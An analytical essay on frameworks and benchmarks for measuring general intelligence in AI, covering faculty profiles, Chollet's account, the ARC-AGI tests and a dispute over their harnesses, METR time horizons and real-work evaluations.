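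The 2026 framework by Burnell and colleagues has a different list of ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones. Burnell and colleagues leave speed off the list because it depends partly on hardware, but they want testers to measure it separately. Social cognition is a full faculty in this framework, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues give working out what other people think and know only 2 points out of 100.

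Burnell and colleagues propose three steps:

1. Test the system on many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private and vary in format and difficulty, and an outside party should check both the tasks and the results.
2. Give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a large and demographically representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school.
3. Work out what percentage of those people the system outperforms on each faculty, and report all ten results with their uncertainty.

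The human sample improves on earlier comparisons with an idealised educated adult because it uses measured people. Beating the median person on all ten faculties would be a demanding standard. If the faculties were unrelated, only about one person in 1,000 would meet it (0.5¹⁰). Human abilities are correlated, so the true share would be higher, but most people are below average at something. Scoring below the median on one faculty therefore can't show that a system lacks general intelligence. Scoring below nearly everyone on one is stronger evidence, and Burnell and colleagues expect such a system to fail at some real tasks that most people can do. They say researchers still need to test this link between the faculties and practical performance.

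The framework doesn't yet provide much evidence about actual systems. Burnell and colleagues published profiles only of hypothetical systems, and half the faculties lack good tests. In March 2026 Google launched a competition with $200,000 in prizes for tests of the five faculties with the largest gaps: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Many of the good tests are public, so their questions may be in models' training data.

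The two frameworks could also disagree about memory. Burnell and colleagues would test a whole system, including its built-in tools. A model that kept reliable notes and consulted them weeks later might do well on their memory tests, even if Hendrycks and colleagues dismissed the notes as a contortion. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that having a system look up a historical date online tests its ability to search rather than its memory. They suggest at least giving human test-takers the same tools.

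### Whether human test theory carries over to machines

Psychologists derived CHC theory from correlations between people's test scores. Language models' scores are correlated too. The earlier analysis of 19 models found one dominant component, and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found a general factor in the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks. These results could be read as evidence that the models have something like *g*.

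However, a common factor can appear without any general ability. A company could sell a chess engine, a translation program and a route planner as one package and improve all three every year. Across ten yearly versions, the three scores would rise together, and a single factor would account for nearly all the variation, even though the package contained three narrow programs. Language models have improved in a somewhat similar way, as developers trained them on more kinds of task. *A Definition of AGI* cites two studies from 2024 that found a high correlation between AI systems' abilities and the computing power used to train them.

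More training could also have given the models a real general ability. But a common factor would probably appear either way, so the correlations do little to distinguish this from many separate improvements. Comparing models with the same amount of training would provide better evidence. If the models that were better at writing code were also better at interpreting poems, a shared ability would be more plausible. Researchers could also train a model on one kind of task and see whether it improved at unrelated ones.

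The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index is convenient for tracking progress because benchmark scores tend to rise together, but it is weak evidence of breadth. Two models with quite different strengths can have the same score, and the index doesn't reflect abilities that no benchmark tests. The original GPT-4 scored 126, and Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scored 162. Later models have scored higher. Small differences in score don't even rank models reliably. The plausible range for Fable 5 was 159 to 166, which overlaps almost completely with the range for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro.

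Looking at which questions people and models get wrong is a more direct way to check whether human tests carry over. Haznitrama and colleagues adapted three tests that psychologists use to isolate particular abilities: Raven's matrices, the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, and a test of spatial working memory. In the card sorting test, people work out a hidden sorting rule that then changes without warning. In the memory test, they open boxes to find hidden tokens and try not to return to boxes they have already ruled out.

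People and models had trouble with different parts of the box test. The hard part for the 11 human participants was remembering which boxes they had opened. They scored about 0.90 out of 1 from memory and 0.98 when they could see a record of their moves. The models always had the full record, yet several scored close to zero on the harder picture version. GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the researchers added a text description to the pictures, even though the text contained no new information. On Raven's matrices, people did much better with pictures (81%) than with a symbolic text version (about 44%), while the models did better with text.

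The human samples were tiny and the models date from 2025, so the exact scores matter less than the pattern. A low score on the box test suggests poor memory in a person, but in these models it suggested trouble reading the picture or using information that was already available. The tests are still useful, since a model that fails can't do the task. But a tester can't assume that a failure has the same cause in a model as in a person, or that it predicts the same difficulties elsewhere.

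### Reliability on easy questions

Average scores can also hide inconsistency within a single ability. A model may answer a question correctly on one attempt and get it wrong on another, or fail when someone changes a detail. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models for this inconsistency, using a benchmark that Google published in November. Its 544 questions are easy for most people and come in groups of four close variants. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the front mugs have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

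The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required consistently correct answers across repeated tries and all the variants in a group, the average fell to about 86%. The best score was 92.4%, which *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) attributes to GPT-6.2 Astra. Each of the five could solve every group at least some of the time, so they mostly had the ability but used it unreliably.

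Part of the drop is arithmetic, since a model with an independent 97% chance of getting each answer right would get four in a row right only about 89% of the time. People make careless mistakes too, so the models' consistency should be compared with people's on the same questions. Kelly and colleagues also included an original question only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 had failed it in a way that looked absurd. The scores therefore don't measure how often models fail at easy tasks in general, but they do show that some absurd failures remained in late 2026, even in models that excel at mathematics.

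Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with vision than with text. GPT-5's low visual score and the results on the box test also indicate poor vision, so it is one of the better-supported gaps in the profile. The gap may be closing, since Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant progress on the exam over the previous six months. The case of the blind adult suggests that poor vision is much stronger evidence against an AI matching people in every domain than against it having general intelligence.

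## Learning unfamiliar tasks and the ARC-AGI tests

Tests of breadth mostly measure what a system can already do. Chollet instead defines intelligence by how efficiently a system learns something new. Suppose two pianists with similar training learn to play a piece equally well, but one takes a week and the other takes a year. On this view, the first is more intelligent, at least at the piano.

### Chollet's account of intelligence

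The Decoder's *Francois Chollet on the end of scaling* reports that Chollet compares skill to travelling on existing roads and intelligence to building new ones. His 2019 paper, *On the Measure of Intelligence*, makes the idea more precise by comparing a system's skill at a task with three other quantities.

Priors are what the system knows about the task before it starts learning, including knowledge supplied by a programmer or, in people, by evolution. Experience is the information the system takes in while it learns. Generalisation difficulty is how much of the solution the system still has to work out after practice. It is zero if the practice covered everything, and high if the real task requires something that was not part of the practice.

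For each task, Chollet in effect multiplies the skill the system reaches by the generalisation difficulty, then divides by priors plus experience. He defines the system's intelligence as the average of these results over a range of tasks. A chess engine that has played millions of practice games may be extremely skilled, but it gets little credit because it needed so much experience.

On this account, a test task should be new to both the system and its developer. A developer who knows the task in advance can build in a solution, and the score then reflects the developer's intelligence. Comparisons between the system and people must also account for what each already knew. Chollet therefore proposes tasks that rely only on "core knowledge", which people have from early childhood: an understanding that objects persist and that some things act on purpose, and simple ideas about number, shape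 and space.

### Legg and Hutter's formula

Legg and Hutter's 2007 definition, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, comes with a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

- π is the agent whose intelligence is in question, and Υ(π) is its score.
- μ is an environment, which responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards. E contains every environment that a computer could simulate, with rewards scaled so that they never total more than 1.
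- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it.

The term 2^(−K(μ)) gives simple environments more weight. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1 in 1,024, while one with a 20-bit program has a weight of about 1 in a million. A chess engine scores close to zero because chess is only one of infinitely many environments.

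Nobody can compute the score, because there are infinitely many environments and no general way to find K. Someone who has a 500-bit program for an environment would need to show that no shorter program does the same job. But some shorter programs run forever, and Turing proved that no general method can identify all the programs that do. The lengths also depend on the programming language, so changing the language can change how two agents rank. Chollet's quantities have similar problems because he also defines them using shortest programs.

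The two accounts differ over knowledge a system has from the start. Legg and Hutter's formula has no term for priors or experience, so an agent with a built-in solution to an environment gets at least as much credit as one that has to discover it. Fast learning raises an agent's score only because it leaves more time to collect rewards. In practice, researchers who favour either account have to choose a limited set of tasks and hope it is representative.

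### The first two ARC-AGI tests

Chollet released such a set, now called ARC-AGI-1, with his 2019 paper. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then applies it to a new grid. In an easy task, the rule might be to recolour the largest shape. Chollet and Mike Knoop founded a nonprofit, the ARC Prize Foundation, in 2024 to run the tests. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives the history of the tests. People take about 30 seconds per task on average.

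Progress on ARC-AGI-1 was slow for five years, even as language models improved rapidly at other tasks. In a 2020 contest with 913 teams, the winner solved about 20% of the private tasks with a program that searched through combinations of hand-written operations. The 2024 winner reached 53.5%. The breakthrough for general-purpose models came with OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reason at length before they answer.

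The foundation released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. It has the same format, but the tasks combine several rules and take people about five minutes. More than 400 untrained people tried the tasks to make sure people could solve every one. At first GPT-4.5 scored 0% and o3 scored 1% or 2%. By the end of the year the best commercial model had reached 37.6%, according to ARC Prize (2025), and in June 2026 Claude Fable 5 scored 89.2%.

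Some of this progress probably came from practice on similar puzzles. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3, the model's written reasoning referred to colours by the numbers that ARC-AGI files use, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor the numbering. A developer could also have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them and train on the solutions that prove correct. ARC Prize believed that models were overfitting to the two tests but couldn't tell whether developers had intended it. In Chollet's terms, such a model has a lot of experience and faces little generalisation difficulty, so its high score is weaker evidence of intelligence.

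### How ARC-AGI-3 works

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small video games. On each turn the player sees a 64 × 64 grid of coloured cells and takes one action, such as pressing a key or clicking on a cell. Nobody explains the controls, the rules or the goal, and the games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. The first level is easy, and later levels require the player to combine what they have learned. One game, which appears in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, is a maze with guards and moving patrols.

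The foundation tested 486 members of the public on 414 candidate games. Ten people tried each game, and a game was eligible only if at least two of them finished every level on their first encounter. The final set has 135 games, of which 25 are public. The private games mostly use different mechanics from the public ones, so that practising on the public games helps less.

ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports a human score of 100%, meaning that people can solve every game, not that a typical person does. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the gameplay logs that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

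Scores depend on how many actions a system takes compared with people. The official scorer, as *VISTA* (2026) describes it, calculates the following for each level that the system completes:

level score = the smaller of 1.15 and (h ÷ a)²

Here a is the number of actions the system took, and h is the median number among first-time players who finished the level. An unfinished level scores zero. Squaring the ratio penalises trial and error heavily, so a system that takes ten times as many actions as the human baseline scores 1%. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a system can reason for any length of time between them.

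Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, out of a total of 15. Suppose the human baseline is 20 actions on every level. A system takes 20 actions on each of the first two levels and 40 on each of the next two, and never finishes the fifth. Its level scores are 1, 1, 0.25, 0.25 and 0, so its score for the game is:

(1 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.25 + 5 × 0) ÷ 15 ≈ 32%

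A game score also can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, which here is 10/15, or 67%. The overall result is the average of the game scores, not the percentage of games solved. For example, a system that finished every level but always took 26% more actions than the baseline would score about 63%.

### From under 1% to nearly 100%

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, every frontier model scored below 1%. The best result in the ARC Prize Foundation's April paper was 0.5%, by Claude Opus 4.6. Opus 4.8 later reached 1.5%, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%.

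GPT-6 Astra followed in early September, and ARC Prize published two scores for it on the private games used to test commercial models. Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's memory features. In a run with those features, it took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many per level on average. The baseline excludes people who gave up on a level, so it is somewhat harder to beat than the median of everyone tested.

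Before launch, the foundation expected people to keep needing fewer actions than AI even after models began to solve the games. It now finds that frontier models usually need about as few actions as a person once they have worked out a game's mechanics. Replays show Astra recording positions, rules and plans in a compact shorthand that it made up as it played.

| Test | Released | Typical human time | Early AI scores | Best score by November 2026 |
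| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | 30 seconds per task | About 20% (2020 contest winner) | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 5 minutes per task | 0% to 2% | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 7 minutes per attempt at a game | 0.1% to 0.5% | 100% |

Other developers soon caught up. ARC Prize's *Results* lists November scores of 100% for GPT-6.2, 99.1% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2. It doesn't give the harness for each score, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* says that results may come from either type. GPT-6 is listed at 99.95%, which matches its result with OpenAI's memory features rather than its 62.7% without them. The November scores may also depend on such features, so they don't show that any model gets near 100% with the standard harness.

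Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3. Skill at the grid puzzles in the first two tests apparently doesn't guarantee skill at the games in the third, although the missing harness labels make this comparison uncertain too.

### Whether preserved memory is outside help

The foundation originally planned to publish official scores without any harness beyond a minimal interface. It had good reason to distrust harnesses. Researchers at Duke University built one using a few public games, and it raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game. On another game, the model scored 0% with or without the harness, because the strategies people had built into it didn't carry over.

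In July, OpenAI complained that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action. The model had access to its past moves and brief notes, but not to the reasoning behind them. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest parts. OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One retains the private reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarises older material instead of deleting it. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

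Some coverage compared the 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%, but Opus 5's score came from private games. Ted Sanders, who co-wrote OpenAI's post, estimated on Hacker News that Sol would score roughly 30% on those games, about the same as Opus 5.

The foundation now publishes results with two harnesses. The standard one gives every model the same simple interface and carries forward whatever notes the model chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own features for preserving reasoning and summarising long conversations. For Astra, the difference was large at every setting for how much the model reasons:

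| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better at the lowest reasoning setting with preserved memory than at the highest setting with the standard harness. With the standard harness, it did better at "none" than at "low". This might be chance, or a model with no private reasoning may do more of its reasoning in its visible replies, which the standard harness keeps.

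One argument for counting memory as part of the system is that the human testers remembered what they had been thinking a minute earlier, and ARC Prize's testing policy is meant to give people and machines the same procedure. A person who lost every thought after each move would probably play badly too, and nobody would attribute that to low intelligence. Another argument is that the settings contain no information about the games. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet made this distinction in his reply to OpenAI. He ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark but accepted general settings that are open to all of a developer's customers, provided the tester reports the settings and the cost.

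However, the standard harness lets a model save anything it needs in its notes. Choosing what to write down is a useful skill, and the foundation believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games this way. A common interface also makes models easier to compare. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. Outsiders also can't examine what the model carried from one turn to the next, because the preserved reasoning is hidden.

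The argument for including memory seems stronger when the question is whether a system can learn. The Duke harness supplied part of the solution, whereas OpenAI's settings preserved what the model had already worked out. The standard result still matters because it shows that Astra learns less well when it has to rely on its own notes. Astra also improved greatly on Sol in both conditions, from 7.8% to 62.7% with the standard harness and from about 30% (Sanders's estimate) to 99.9% with preserved memory.

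Neither harness tests lasting memory. The adapter helps a model remember within a game, but a model could score 100% and remember nothing the next day. Astra's result therefore doesn't answer the objection that *A Definition of AGI* raised when it gave GPT-5 a zero for long-term memory storage.

### Whether ARC Prize moved the goalposts

On the day Astra launched, ARC Prize called the result a major milestone but said it was "not claiming that it is AGI". It added that it had said at launch that a near-perfect score would not be "proof of achieving AGI".

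People who suspect goalpost-moving can point to how the test was presented in the spring. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* described it as an alarm for AGI. The foundation wrote that its official leaderboard would help the public judge how close models were to human-level general intelligence. It also defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and Astra had just matched people on the foundation's measure of efficiency. In March, a user in the forum thread *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions* had predicted that models would soon score highly and that Chollet would say companies had gamed the test and release ARC-AGI-4.

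The record mostly supports the foundation, though less clearly than its statement suggests. The launch announcement doesn't discuss what a perfect score would prove, and the phrase "proof of achieving AGI" doesn't appear in the April version of the technical paper. But the paper does call the gap between AI and human-level AGI "a moving target" that requires new tests as models improve. Chollet had also said in December 2024 that AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI, a criterion that passing any one test wouldn't meet. ARC Prize repeated this criterion a year later.

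Several changes also made ARC-AGI-3 easier for models. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the baseline at launch was the second-best of ten players, and a system got no extra credit for beating it. By April the baseline was the median of those who finished, and a system could earn up to 115% on a level. The foundation later reworded its prompt to invite models to carry notes forward, and in September it accepted developers' memory features. Contrary to the forum user's prediction, the foundation didn't dismiss Astra's score as gaming.

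Chollet's criterion has its own weakness, since nobody can show conclusively that a system has met it. If test designers can't find a suitable task, they may only have run out of ideas. The criterion could also deny AGI to a system because of a single gap, such as poor vision. People can still find easy tasks that the best models fail, as Humanity's First Exam showed.

Astra did change Chollet's expectations. When ARC-AGI-3 launched, he thought a frontier model would saturate it in about a year, depending on how much developers targeted it, but it took under six months. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reports that he called progress twice as fast as he had foreseen and now expects AGI sooner, but it gives no new date.

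### From closed games to open-ended problems

The games are good evidence that the best AI systems can work out the rules of a small, unfamiliar world in as few actions as people need. A system that could only repeat stored answers would do badly, because the private games are new and random play almost never wins. The main remaining doubt is whether OpenAI trained Astra on large numbers of similar games, which outsiders can't rule out because they can't inspect its training data. If OpenAI did, Astra's score would count for less on Chollet's account.

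Counting only actions doesn't show how much computing Astra uses to choose each one. Its 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while the foundation paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. The finding that Astra learns from few actions still stands, since Chollet's account concerns experience rather than money.

Evidence that the improvement carried over to other tests is mixed. Astra ranked first on Epoch AI's combined index, well ahead of older models. On the Intelligence Index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, it scored 61, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol. If better learning had improved everything a model does, Astra should have pulled ahead on both, although an index of mostly familiar kinds of task might not detect better learning of new ones.

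Every ARC-AGI-3 game has a fixed goal, and the same action in the same situation always has the same result. The player knows that a solution exists and finds out at once when a level is complete. Someone starting a business has none of these advantages. She has to decide what to aim for, and a failure may be due to a bad plan or bad luck. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026) contrasts the games with a trial in which AI agents spent six days on open-ended research. The agents reviewed literature, wrote code and ran experiments competently, but they kept pursuing weak hypotheses, and reviewers rejected their papers. Buntz doesn't identify the agents' models, so the trial is weak evidence about Astra, but it illustrates difficulties that the games leave out.

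The foundation says it is exploring how its next tests could measure open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves AI systems, including itself. Such tests would fill a gap, but they would be hard to reconcile with Chollet's criterion, because most people can't improve an AI system or make an original discovery on demand. An AI that failed them might still have roughly human-level general intelligence. If the foundation treated such a failure as proof that AGI had not arrived, the charge of moving the goalposts would be much stronger.

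## Doing whole jobs and other real-world tasks named in advance

Some researchers have proposed work as the test of general intelligence because a new employee has to learn how the workplace operates, decide which problems matter and make sense of unclear requests. Work also has vague goals and slow feedback, which ARC-AGI-3's games lack, and most jobs existed long before anyone wanted to test an AI system.

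### The employment test and the coffee test

In 2005 the computer scientist Nils Nilsson suggested replacing the Turing test with an "employment test". To pass, AI programs must be able to "perform the jobs ordinarily performed by humans", as quoted in Foresight Institute's *robo habilis*. The measure of progress would be the fraction of those jobs that machines could do acceptably. A slide from one of his lectures lists sample occupations, including receptionist, financial examiner, computer programmer, housekeeping cleaner and roofer's helper.

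Doing whole jobs is a much stricter standard than doing most tasks. Suppose every job consists of 20 equally large tasks and an AI system can do 19 of the 20 tasks in each job. It can do 95% of the work in the economy but no complete job, so it scores zero on Nilsson's measure.

A narrow system could take over almost any single job, as happened with toll collecting. A thousand narrow systems could therefore pass the employment test together even if none of them was general. Nilsson recognized this problem and argued for building general-purpose systems that people could teach to do any of thousands of jobs, instead of a special machine for each.

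The coffee test requires much less. *What is AGI?* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), traces it to Steve Wozniak's 2007 prediction that no robot would ever make coffee in a stranger's home. Every kitchen is different, so the robot can't follow a fixed routine. But a company could train a robot in thousands of kitchens until it made coffee anywhere and did nothing else. MIRI also describes a harder test, proposed by Goertzel, in which a robot enrols at a university, takes classes as people do and earns a degree.

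OpenAI's definition of AGI, outperforming people at most economically valuable work, is close to Nilsson's employment test, but it requires better work than people's rather than just acceptable work. It also counts economic value instead of jobs, so a few highly paid occupations could matter more than many poorly paid ones.

All these standards concern what a system can do, and none requires anyone to lose a job. A firm may keep a bookkeeper whom a machine could replace, because the machine costs more or clients want a person to sign the accounts. Another may dismiss its bookkeeper and then find that the machine can't do the work. Layoffs, growth and profits are therefore a separate kind of evidence from a test of ability.

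### Measurements of real work

OpenAI released GDPval, a benchmark of professional work, in September 2025. Professionals from 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years' experience, wrote tasks based on their own jobs. A task might be to write a legal brief or a nursing care plan, and comes with the files needed to do it. Other professionals compare the model's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. In the first results, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, equalling or beating the expert in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 that December and 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. The blogger thezvi reports in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that the benchmarks OpenAI published with GPT-6.2 include a second, internal version of GDPval.

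The Remote Labor Index, by Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, tests AI agents on complete freelance projects. Its 240 projects include video animation, architecture, product design and game development, and they took the original freelancers a median of about 11 hours. Human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Many failures were obvious, such as corrupted files, missing parts or amateurish drawings. Agents have improved a great deal since then, so 2.5% understates what the best ones can do now.

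METR measures time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled-human time, that it completes half the time. The model itself may finish much faster. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the steps:

1. Skilled people attempt each task, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.
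2. An AI agent attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time, and finds the point where the curve crosses 50%.

Time horizons have grown very quickly, from 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 (the model behind the original ChatGPT) to 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, according to Lee (2026) in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*. The last figure was very uncertain, with a plausible range of 5 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that the model couldn't do. METR has since added harder ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the best public models at up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers. They found that horizons double about every 3.6 months, or grow roughly tenfold each year.

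OpenAI has begun to publish results from its own researchers' daily work. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report from November, agents completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Success depended heavily on the kind of work:

| Type of work | Tasks that agents completed on their own |
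| --- | --- |
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Writing code for systems that serve models | 25% |

The figures for communication, analysis and infrastructure come from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and cover August to October.

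Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's caveat that part of the rise since March may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate. Suppose agents' success rates stay at 79% on monitoring tasks and 25% on the coding tasks in the last row. If monitoring grows from a fifth of delegated tasks to three-fifths, the overall success rate rises from about 36% to 57%, even though the agents haven't improved. If researchers give agents harder work as the agents get better, the overall rate can understate their improvement.

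Epoch AI tested six models on work from its own office. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of them, including the two that top Epoch's Capabilities Index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The trial was small and limited to one organisation, but it compared the newest public models with people whose work the testers know well.

### Why the measurements diverge

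In autumn 2025, the best model matched or beat experts on nearly half of GDPval's tasks, while the best agent completed one in 40 freelance projects. A year later, the best public models had a time horizon longer than three working days, but OpenAI's agents failed more than half of the tasks that would take a researcher an afternoon. These results don't contradict each other, because the tests use different tasks and different criteria for success.

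GDPval's instructions specify what to produce, and METR designs its tasks to be self-contained with clear success criteria, but a manager's request often leaves out the most important part. When OpenAI shortened GDPval's instructions so that the model had to work out some of the context, GPT-5 did worse. The blogger thezvi finds that a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, solves extremely hard problems but still struggles to work out what the user wanted.

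**Checkable answers.** Developers train models heavily on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as whether a program runs, so tests made of such problems probably favour models. A computer can't easily check whether a research plan is worth a month of someone's time. METR's November update also included tasks that require this kind of judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, METR's staff considered none of the new AI evaluations that models designed useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR had earlier found that agents score substantially lower when people judge the whole piece of work than when automatic checks do.

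Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's tasks are too artificial to show much about performance in real jobs, and quotes METR's own list of the differences. The agent doesn't have to coordinate or compete with anyone, it rarely has to conserve a limited resource, and a single mistake rarely makes the whole task fail. Witkin goes too far in concluding that the measure shows almost nothing, since a model that can debug a complicated program for hours clearly has an ability that earlier models lacked. But a good employee also has to know when to ask a colleague and which mistakes would seriously harm the firm.

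METR's human testers are skilled, but they start each task without knowing the project, as a new hire or freelancer would. Someone who has worked on the project for years might finish the same task far sooner. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* mentions estimates that the difference could be as much as tenfold. In that case, METR's 27 hours would be about 2.7 hours for an insider, which is close to the length of the tasks that OpenAI's agents complete about half the time. The match is rough, since the models and tasks differ, but it suggests that familiarity with the project could explain much of the gap between the two figures.

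**The success threshold.** Half the time is a low standard for an employee. METR (2026) notes that some tasks are worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time, because a failure is costly and hard to detect. A simplified version of METR's curve shows how much the threshold matters:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + t ÷ h)

Here t is the length of the task and h is the 50% time horizon. The real curve has an extra number that controls how steeply the success rate falls, which this version sets to 1.

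| Required chance of success | Longest task when h is 27 hours |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 27 hours |
| 80% | 6 hours 45 minutes |
| 90% | 3 hours |
| 98% | 33 minutes |

Every row describes the same model. Depending on the row they chose, a headline writer could truthfully credit it with more than three days of work or with half an hour.

The 50% in a 50% horizon is also an average across tasks, so a model's chance of success on any one task may be much higher or lower. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who could tell these groups apart would get much more use out of the model than one who couldn't.

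Agents seem to fail more often on short tasks in real work than on benchmarks. Naam calculates that they succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Estimates based on METR's benchmark are 41 times as long as the Google figure and 33 times as long as the OpenAI one. A tenfold difference in context can't account for gaps that large, so unclear goals and work that is hard to check probably matter too. The data support the conclusion that benchmark horizons overstate how long a task someone can hand over without checking the result. Naam goes further than this in inferring that forecasts of imminent superintelligence rest on misleading charts.

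Agents can be very useful long before they can work unsupervised. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months, and the median answer to one version of the question was 40% of their team's headcount. In a separate internal survey that Infobae describes, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer plus a model from 2024. Yet the researchers responsible for the main stage of GPT-6 Astra's training credited people with every idea they considered central, and the agents were doing a large share of the tasks but not the researchers' whole job.

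### Metaculus's two questions

People argue about whether the results of these tests amount to AGI after seeing them. Forecasters have to agree beforehand on what would count as AGI, because otherwise nobody could score their predictions. Metaculus, a forecasting website, has two well-known questions of this type: when someone will announce a "weakly general" AI system, and when someone will announce a general one.

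| Requirement | Weakly general AI | General AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conversation | Pass a text-only Turing test of the standard set for the Loebner Prize's silver medal | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try hard to expose the machine |
| Language or knowledge | Score 90% on Winograd schemas, which ask what an ambiguous word such as "it" refers to | Score at least 75% in every subject and 90% on average in MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam |
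| Mathematics or programming | Reach the 75th percentile of students on the SAT mathematics section, having trained on fewer than ten SAT exams | Solve 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, on the first attempt |
| Action | Explore all 24 rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a detailed model car, given a suitable robot body and written instructions |

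Both questions require a single unified system, so a set of specialist programs behind one menu doesn't count. The system should be able to explain its answer to an exam question, for example, or describe what is happening in the game. The requirement for a unified system rules out the thousand narrow machines that could pass Nilsson's test.

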